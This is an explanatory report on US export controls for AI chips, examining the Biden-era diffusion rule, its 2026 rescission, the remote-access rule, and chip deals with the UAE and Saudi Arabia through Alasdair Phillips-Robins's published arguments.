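# Alasdair Phillips-Robins on AI Chip Export Controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

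## Who Phillips-Robins is and how US chip export controls work

Alasdair Phillips-Robins is a lawyer and former US government adviser who writes about export controls on AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run large AI models. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022 and to dozens of other countries since late 2023, mainly by requiring export licences, which are government permissions to ship a particular item to a particular buyer. People have disagreed ever since about how many licences to grant, to whom and in return for what, and Phillips-Robins has taken part in that debate both inside and outside the Commerce Department.

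Phillips-Robins studied history at Cambridge and law at Yale, clerked for a federal appeals judge and worked as an associate editor at the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, according to his undated Carnegie Endowment staff page, *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*. From 2023 to 2025 he was a senior policy adviser to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, on subjects including AI, semiconductors and export controls. Raimondo's department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls. He was at Commerce while BIS wrote the diffusion rule, a set of worldwide limits on AI chip exports released a week before Biden left office. His biographies do not credit him with drafting it. His time there gave him a close view of the system and some stake in how people judge the Biden-era rules.

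He then became a fellow in the technology programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he wrote much of his work with colleagues. Carnegie now lists him as a former fellow but does not give his departure date or new employer. Just Security's undated author page, *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*, still lists him at Carnegie.

### Why AI chips matter

Compute is the processing power available for AI, and its most familiar use is training. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. As a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published its figures. The largest version has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens,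 which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 400 trillion useful operations per chip per second, training would take about 70 days. With a tenth of the chips, it would take almost two years.

Every answer from a finished model also uses processing power, so compute limits how many customers a company can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once. Researchers need compute too, for the many smaller experiments they run to find better training methods.

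The officials who designed the controls therefore saw chips as a military matter. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, compared access to the world's best chips to having better radar than an adversary. He also traced the policy back to the first Trump administration, which had stopped sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. David Feith notes in a paper on the website of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint.

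Export controls on AI chips depend on the fact that few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, followed by AMD, Google and a few others. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Its factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Every stage requires years of accumulated know-how and very expensive facilities, so a newcomer has to catch up at several stages at once. American software and tools are used throughout the supply chain, and the US government uses this to claim authority over chips made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with US technology can need a US licence even if it never passes through the United States.

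Chips differ so much in power that a simple count of them is misleading, so analysts convert quantities into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Nvidia's H200 counts as about one because it has the same processor as the H100. It also has more and faster memory, which the unit ignores, so the conversion understates how useful an H200 is for some work. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about a sixth of the H200's power, so six H20s make roughly one H100-equivalent. The same conversion works with any reference chip. Feith uses Nvidia's newer B300 and compares American production in 2026, about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, China's leading supplier. By those figures, American production is between 43 and 111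 times Huawei's. Nobody outside China knows Huawei's output well, as the wide range suggests.

### How an export licence works

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold has been 4,800 since October 2023.

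If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and states what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose. An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 governs the review. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each of them has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. The reviewers apply the policy that the regulations set for each kind of case, which may be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review.

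BIS may approve the application, deny it or return it "without action", meaning without a decision, often because the application is incomplete or the sale needs no licence. Exporters dislike having applications returned this way. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a firm that represents technology companies, named such returns in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) among the burdens that could stifle American innovation.

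An approval can carry elaborate conditions. For example, under the rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The applicant must also list remote users with headquarters in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, after which BIS and the reviewing agencies decide. Tang and Tran, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, doubt that anyone can check such promises once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect the chips or hide behind shell companies.

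When the four departments disagree, the case goes first to an Operating Committee, whose chair comes from Commerce and decides after hearing the other departments. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, but some delays, such as waiting for more information from the applicant, don't count toward that limit, and politically sensitive cases can take far longer.

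BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Revocation stops further shipments but doesn't bring back chips already running in a foreign data centre, so the government's leverage over a buyer comes largely from the chips the buyer still wants. Licence conditions last only as long as the licence requirement. When Commerce dropped that requirement for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, the limits on Chinese remote use of Emirati data centres ended too, because they existed only as licence terms. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors make this point in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

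### Country groups and the controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS sorts countries into groups labeled with a letter and a number, and a country can be in several at once. Group A:5 contains close allies, mostly in Europe and Asia. The D groups contain countries of concern, numbered by the reason: D:1 for national security in general, D:2 for nuclear weapons, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The United Arab Emirates was in D:3 and D:4 until the 2026 change put it in A:5.

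The chip controls began in August 2022, when US officials told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). A former official told the magazine that the plan was already well under way, and that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan that month added urgency. The public rules followed on 7 October 2022, a few weeks after Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. They covered chips that met thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

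The second test, for connection speed, left a loophole. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the same processing power as the originals but slower connections. BIS closed the loophole on 17 October 2023 by dropping the connection test and judging chips by their processing power and their processing power per unit of chip area. On the same day, it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its list of restricted parties, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

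Two other changes in the 2023 rules mattered more for the rest of the world. BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to the other D:5 countries and to those in D:1 and D:4, with an exception for close partners. That brought in the Gulf states, Vietnam and much of Central Asia. BIS also began to look at a buyer's parent company. Since 17 November 2023, a firm headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery.

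Both were responses to diversion, in which legally exported chips are passed to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. Before the change, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could have a subsidiary buy them in a third country, or could find a local firm there willing to resell them.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which left exporters unsure whether older provisions, including the 2023 rule on parent companies, still applied. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, described the resulting question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 rule had applied all along. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026),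 a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the matter as closed for future sales.

Diversion is hard to measure because the people involved hide it. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, enough to fill fifteen 100-megawatt data centres. This is a high estimate based on the firm's own data, and other methods could give a different total, but even half that amount would be a large diversion.

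### Remote access

A company can also use chips without owning them by renting time on a data centre abroad, which is called remote access. It sends its data over the internet and gets back a trained model or answers. Export law developed around objects that cross borders, and it fits this arrangement badly. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving a foreign customer remote use of cloud software is not in itself an export. Companies have relied widely on those opinions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In early 2026, Tang and Tran called cloud rental "a path of least resistance" for firms that cannot import the hardware.

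BIS changed its approach in November 2026 with a new rule that aims to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. It still controls exports of the chips themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a twentieth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1.

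Customers can try to get around any threshold by splitting up the work. Some specialists Tang and Tran consulted thought a customer might spread a sensitive job over about ten clusters, and catching that would require a limit ten times lower. The November rule partly addresses this by adding together data centres that are networked to work as one. It does less about customers who rent small amounts from unconnected providers. Chips inside the United States are a separate problem because nobody exports them. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export-control authority to cloud services, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

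### The three disputes

Phillips-Robins has argued about three uses of these powers. The first is the diffusion rule, which BIS released on 13 January 2025 (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) describe it as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other governments. People still disagree about what should replace it. The second is what the United States should ask of the Gulf states in return for chips. The third is how many chips to sell to China, an open question since BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened the H200 to case-by-case review. Current rules are meant to keep China's chips a generation behind, but Phillips-Robins wants them to preserve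 America's lead in total compute, according to the summary of his article on AI Frontiers' *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*.

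## The diffusion rule and what should replace it

The diffusion rule was a response to chip diversion. The 2023 controls did not cover a Malaysian or Brazilian company with no Chinese parent, and BIS knew little about where that company's chips went next. In January 2025, BIS responded by requiring a licence for chip exports to every country but exempting most sales.

The official text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives the reasons for it. Officials expected that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (over two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1) would make it much easier to threaten US security. They wanted to keep the clusters that could train the strongest models in places where theft and misuse were unlikely.

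### How the rule worked

BIS divided the world into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could get chips with little more than a signed certificate. BIS kept its existing strict rules for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The middle group included everyone else, such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the Gulf states.

A company in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it certified that its purchases from all sellers stayed under that limit. The exporter had to ship directly to the final owner.

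Exporters had to apply for an ordinary licence for larger orders. BIS would presume approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100-equivalents, and would then refuse further applications. It could raise the cap by up to 100% for a country whose government gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips.

Data centre companies could also apply for trusted status, which let them import chips without a licence for each order. A cloud company from the favoured group could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies from other countries, such as India, could apply for a national version, with an allowance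 that rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents per company per country in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose those figures to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

Chips under these national allowances did not count against the 50,000. Critics often miss this. For example, Gayed (2026) writes in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that more than 120 countries faced hard national caps on compute. The 50,000 limit applied to ordinary licences, so a middle-group country with several trusted companies could have received far more chips.

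The rule also covered model weights, which, unlike chips, a thief can copy once and send anywhere. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and it would normally refuse one outside the favoured group. Companies from favoured countries could still store such weights in a middle-group country if they met security standards. BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal those. Customers around the world could still use the strongest models over the internet.

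### Control, promotion and leverage

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. A week earlier, as the Trump administration prepared to repeal the rule, Phillips-Robins and his Carnegie colleague Sam Winter-Levy set out the alternatives in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They used three goals that Winter-Levy had described elsewhere: control (keeping powerful chips and models in safe hands), promotion (selling American AI products as widely as possible) and leverage (using access to chips to win concessions from other governments). Biden's officials had tried to achieve some of each. A new rule could do the same with revised country tiers, or it could strongly favour one goal.

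The strictest option would be an American monopoly, with licences required for exports to every country and mostly refused. Chips that stay in the United States are hard to smuggle to China, and foreign governments can't seize data centres on American soil. The idea had some political support. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reply that a monopoly would slow down the companies it was meant to help. American developers need more electricity than the United States can quickly supply, and Australia, Canada and Norway have it. Cloud companies also need data centres near their foreign customers, because distance slows the service and some countries require data to stay within their borders.

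Their objection about allies is the stronger one. Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China in cooperation with Washington. If the United States cut them off from AI chips, they might loosen those restrictions, and Chinese chipmakers could then catch up quickly.

The opposite course was to repeal the rule without replacing it. The software company Oracle wanted to "flood the zone" with American products. The attraction is that exporters sell more, BIS reviews less, and foreign customers build on American technology. The two authors think returning to the controls of 2024, which still covered the Gulf and Central Asia, would be "far from the worst outcome", though smuggling through Southeast Asia would continue. They think dropping every control outside the embargoed countries would be much worse, because the United States would lose its bargaining power, and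 subsidies, light regulation and low wages would draw data centres to countries that do not share American interests.

A third option was to require licences everywhere and negotiate them country by country, which could win large concessions. The authors suggest asking India to lower trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and crack down on chip smuggling, and asking the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors. But they doubt the government could manage it. The Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and it never reached a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Dozens of such negotiations at once, together with thousands of licence applications that four departments must review, could unintentionally halt exports. Officials in a hurry might also accept too little in return, and the authors give the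 example of trading chips for larger purchases of American soybeans.

They conclude that some form of country tiers is best, because a standing framework settles most cases in advance and leaves officials free to negotiate the few that matter. This is a good argument about administrative capacity, but they compare a repaired version of the tiers with fairly extreme versions of the alternatives, which favours their choice. A government could, for instance, bargain with five or six large buyers and leave everyone else alone. The administration later made bilateral deals, starting in the Gulf.

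### The five repairs

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say plainly that the Biden administration made mistakes in the rule, and they propose five changes.

| Part of the rule | January 2025 version | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured countries | United States and 18 partners | Add Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the EU, including Poland and Portugal |
| Moving up from the middle group | Not mentioned | State openly that a good enough offer can earn it |
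| Purchases without a licence | About 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year | About 300, doubling each year for three years |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000, or up to 100,000 with a government agreement | Higher for India, and higher again with an agreement |
| Trusted cloud companies | At most 7% in one middle-group country and 25% in all of them | Drop the 7% limit and keep overall limits |

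The lower licence-free threshold is aimed at shell companies. Under the rule, a smuggler with 30 of them could import about 51,000 H100-equivalents in a year without a licence, as much as the cap for a whole country. With a threshold of 300 per company, the total would be 9,000. But the proposal would also double the threshold each year to keep up with better chips. It would reach 2,400 after three doublings, exceeding the rule's threshold of about 1,700, so the limit would be tighter for about three years. Chips would by then be more powerful, so a smuggler would need fewer of them to reach the threshold.

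Dropping the 7% limit has larger effects. Under the rule, an American cloud company with AI chips equivalent to 1,000,000 H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. Without the 7% limit, but with the 25% limit still in place, it could put all 250,000 in one country. Four companies of that size could together put 1,000,000 there, compared with 280,000 under the rule.

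The schedule of national allowances suggests that the 7% limit would have done more for national security than Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say. They argue that it would have done little, given the 25% limit and the security standards that trusted companies had to meet. But BIS set each allowance at roughly the cluster size it thought the most advanced training would have needed a year earlier. The allowance for the last quarter of 2026 was about 270,000 H100-equivalents, so BIS expected frontier training to need about that many in late 2025. The company in the example could have put nearly all of a cluster that size in one middle-group country under the repair, but only about a quarter of it under the rule.

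This is hard to reconcile with the authors' own fear that a core technology will move to the Gulf and other places that do not share American interests. They would let companies choose the country, and companies tend to go where power is cheap and governments offer subsidies, which is the same outcome they fear from full repeal. In their defence, an American owner would run the chips under American security rules and might spread them over several sites, and the total outside the favoured group would stay the same. But a government that hosts 250,000 chips can still put more pressure on their owner than one that hosts 70,000. Raising the 7% limit, or lifting it only for countries with a government agreement, would have fitted their argument better.

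### The case against the rule

Critics mainly argued that the rule would push customers towards China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned in January 2025 that the rule pressed other countries to choose between the United States and China, and that many would prefer China because it was not threatening to cut them off. Nvidia also opposed the rule from the start, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes, but it had a financial interest because it stood to lose sales.

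Partner governments such as India and Israel complained that BIS had left them out of the favoured group. The list also split the European Union by including Germany and Spain but not Poland or Portugal.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy largely agree with the critics about the partners, and two of their five repairs would move those countries up or give them more chips. They don't accept the complaint about complexity. They argue that the rule was complicated because it had to protect the American lead, keep chips from China, help American exporters, draw partners closer and slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and that anyone who tries something simpler will face the same problems. That explains why a rule would have many parts, but it doesn't show that BIS needed each of these parts, and they would drop one themselves.

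Nobody can test the warning about China directly, because the rule was never enforced. Chinese suppliers had little to offer in the short run. By the figures Feith uses, Huawei's 2026 production is at most about a fortieth of America's. ITIF's argument is stronger over ten years than over two, because a government that fears being cut off has reason to support a rival supplier well before that supplier makes good chips.

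### The rescission and what followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes BIS's explanation that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would "stymie American innovation". BIS promised "a much simpler rule" in its place.

The promise produced nothing for 18 months, and the old rule remained in the regulations in the meantime. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule remained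 legally in effect, and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Companies that had trusted a press release had reason to worry, because the government has five years to bring a case for an export violation, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. This removed the country caps, the licence-free allowance, the trusted-company programme and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster lists two provisions that remain, an exception for companies that make or store chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The rescission is an interim final rule, so it already applies, though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

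The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also contains the nearest thing to a replacement for the diffusion rule. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries that the department says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one. The older licence requirements continue for other countries, including Vietnam and much of Central Asia.

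Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported the new rule as a tightening, while Gayed calls it "one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy". Both descriptions are fair, because the rule is stricter than what BIS was enforcing in October 2026 but much looser than what it had published in January 2025.

Of the four options, the new rule is closest to the mild version of repeal, with a longer list of risky countries. Buyers in Poland and Switzerland no longer face caps, which achieves much of the first repair. The rule goes further on trusted companies than the authors wanted, since it removes the 25% and 50% limits as well as the 7% limit. It is also hardly simple, because it amends ten parts of the export regulations and requires exporters to find out who rents computing power from their customers. That lends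 some support to the authors' claim that the problem itself is complicated.

### Did smuggling only move?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred a worldwide framework because they thought regional controls would push smuggling elsewhere. Smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Gulf and Central Asia. If Washington put controls on Southeast Asia, they wrote, smuggling would probably shift again, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America", and force more rounds of controls.

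The November list seems to partly match the authors' prediction, since it includes Brazil but not India, the first place they named. The Commerce secretary can add more countries, which suggests that the department expects to need further rounds. But the timing does not fit the mechanism the authors described. BIS listed Brazil on the same day as Malaysia and Thailand, so the new Malaysian licence requirement cannot have driven smugglers to Brazil. Informal pressure on Southeast Asian sellers may have started earlier and had that effect, or Brazil may have become risky because more data centres were being built there. A country's listing reflects the department's judgement of risk and is weak evidence of how many chips passed through that country.

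The earlier shift is better evidence because the controls on the Gulf came before the Southeast Asian cases. But nobody has published counts by country from before and after the controls. A total for China, such as the 1.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis estimates, cannot show whether chips came through Malaysia instead of the Gulf or in addition to it. Some of the trade may not have been smuggling. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether the loophole for Chinese subsidiaries abroad had ever existed. Renting chips was also still lawful. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 advanced chips remotely.

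The evidence supports the claim that smuggling shifts to new routes, but it doesn't settle whether the volume also falls. A smuggler who loses a route has to find new buyers, new paperwork and new officials to deceive, so fewer chips may get through, and at a higher price. Country-by-country controls could then be worth having even if new ones are always needed. The worldwide rule that the authors preferred would not have stopped smuggling completely either. Chips could still have leaked out of favoured countries, where BIS required little more than a certificate, or through the licence-free allowance that the authors wanted to cut. The advantage of a worldwide rule is that controls are already in place when a new route opens, whereas BIS took about three years to extend its controls from the Gulf to Malaysia.

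## Chips as leverage in the Gulf and other countries

The Trump administration gave up the diffusion rule just before the president's trip to the Gulf in May 2025, and within days announced chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries still needed licences under the 2023 controls, which Washington could use to bargain. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an early analysis that Phillips-Robins co-wrote for Just Security, gives the reported terms. The UAE could import about 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the state-run Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres on a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Humain, a new state-backed Saudi company, would start with 18,000 chips.

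### Four tests for a chip deal

*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposed four things to check: the number of chips, who gets them, the security conditions, and what the Gulf countries give up. It appeared on 16 May, when most of the deals' terms were still secret.

They considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. That is enough for some worrying work, such as modelling nuclear weapons, but customers can already rent that much computing power remotely, so a limit at that level would achieve little. They became concerned at about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years, which would put Gulf companies on course to build data centres as large as those of the leading American developers. A single company with more than a million by 2027 could build the largest training cluster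 in the world. They count one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s, so G42's fifth would come to 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, and the company would pass 400,000 in its second year.

On the second test, they preferred several competing buyers to one state-backed company. For large shipments, they preferred American subsidiaries or joint ventures, because US officials can hold an American owner responsible. The Emirati deal looked better on this test, with four-fifths of the chips going to American companies, but nobody outside the talks knew whether those companies would own their chips or rent them from G42.

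They wanted fairly strict security conditions. Buyers would have to cut ownership ties with China, remove Huawei equipment, report where their chips were and ask Washington before passing any on. Chinese customers could not use the chips remotely to train advanced models or for military and intelligence work. They could still rent computing power for ordinary purposes, because the authors saw some benefit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on foreign cloud services.

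The authors ranked an end to Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors near the top of the concessions Washington could seek. American investors already face limits on such investment, and sovereign wealth funds could greatly speed up Chinese progress. Washington could also ask for an end to joint military exercises with China. The authors gave little weight to promises of investment in the United States, which often include projects already under way.

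An observer can use the four tests to decide what to examine in a deal, but not to weigh one thing against another. Two people could agree on the answers to all four and still disagree about whether, for example, an end to Emirati investment in Chinese AI would justify 500,000 chips a year.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the deals focus on the total amount of computing power on the American side. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes a "compute marathon" with China in which the United States has to expand abroad as well as at home. The Gulf has energy, money and governments that can build quickly, and its data centres can serve customers in Asia and Africa. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* adds that Gulf funds could pay for American cloud services in poorer countries, where China currently spends more government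 money on AI infrastructure. Microsoft and G42 already have such a project in Kenya.

According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, the administration also believed that controls cost American companies revenue they could have spent on research and jobs. It was betting that the gains from open competition would outweigh the greater risk of leaks.

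Chip access had already changed Emirati behaviour once, in 2024, when G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. The sale helped clear the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. According to the Lawfare article, however, the stakes went to another investment vehicle controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who also controlled G42. So the leverage worked on G42, but the Emirati state may have given up very little.

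The need to keep China out is a weaker argument for selling chips to the Gulf than it sounds, at least for the next few years. The Middle East Institute warns that turning the Gulf states away would let China supply them instead. But Just Security cites projections that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, which is fewer than the UAE's proposed yearly allowance of better chips and less than Chinese buyers alone wanted. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. The Gulf states had no other large supplier, which is a good reason to demand a lot in return for chips rather than hurry to sell them. The argument for selling gets stronger if Chinese production grows a lot before the Gulf's data centres need replacement chips.

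### Six months for 35,000 chips

Commerce approved the first large sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025, six months after the trip. Soliman writes that "both companies" can buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 in total. 35,000 each is more likely, because the July 2026 article in Just Security says the shipments are enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. By Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, and 17,500 would need only 35.

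Even on the generous reading, G42 was approved for about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought, and Humain for about 6% of the 600,000 chips over three years that it had announced. Each company's share would be roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, far below the level that worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Deliveries were also slow. Humain had some of its chips by December, but by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

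The two authors had warned just before the deals that bargaining country by country could clog the licensing system. Exports did stall, but because of disagreement inside the government rather than the number of negotiations and applications. Commerce reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before it approved the sales, the State Department hinted at worries about sensitive technology, and members of Congress raised the UAE's ties with China. The Gulf dispute involved only two countries and few applications. When BIS eased its controls on the UAE in 2026, it expected to save about 50 applications a year.

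Phillips-Robins's 2025 article in Just Security came closer, suggesting that officials wary of China, having lost the first round, might try to slow licences and add conditions. A defender of bargaining could reply that some of the delay was part of the bargaining, since Commerce held back chips until it got something in return. But Commerce got progress on investment, the kind of promise that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy trusted least.

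### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 Commerce moved the UAE out of the two groups of countries of concern and into A:5, the group of close allies. The rule's text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires a licence for a shipment of advanced chips unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) also points to a carve-out for these chips, though much of the press reported that the whole country could now import them without a licence.

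The list covers Emirati government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. None of them faces a limit on the number of chips. BIS also "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm.

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors argued in Just Security that month that the administration had given away control over compute, perhaps one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, for very little. The security conditions on the earlier shipments no longer applied. The US government would know less about what happened in Emirati data centres and would have less legal power to act. In return, Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. The authors found no new security commitments and no visible concessions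 on China or Russia.

The text of the rule supports their point about oversight, and in one respect goes further. When another company asks to join the list, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications and can appeal against approvals, have no stated role in this decision.

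The rule is better on ownership than the article suggests. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and the companies have to apply again if they are not American-owned by then. American ownership is close to what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended for large shipments, and the deadline gives the UAE a reason to make the change. But the companies can import as many chips as Nvidia will sell them in the nine months before the deadline, and those chips will stay in the UAE even if the approvals expire.

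The administration gave mostly military reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It adds that the UAE is committed to preventing diversion and has reaffirmed its promise to match its AI projects with investment in American ones. Reaffirming that promise is not a new concession, but the help against Iran may well have been valuable, and a count of concessions on AI and China alone would leave it out. The dispute is partly about whether the US should trade chips for that kind of help at all. In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had allowed for wider requests, including better military access, but only if security conditions were central to the deal.

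Private money makes the bargain harder to judge. Just Security reports that before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser paid $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency business started by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX used the business's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The order of events doesn't prove that these deals led to the approvals. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

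Just Security's authors expected the scrutiny to grow if Congress changed hands, and Democrats won control of it in November 2026. They can hold hearings and demand documents once the new Congress sits in January, but the president can veto a bill to reverse the rule. A later administration could reverse it without a bill. BIS issued the rule without public notice or comment, as the law allows, and could withdraw it the same way.

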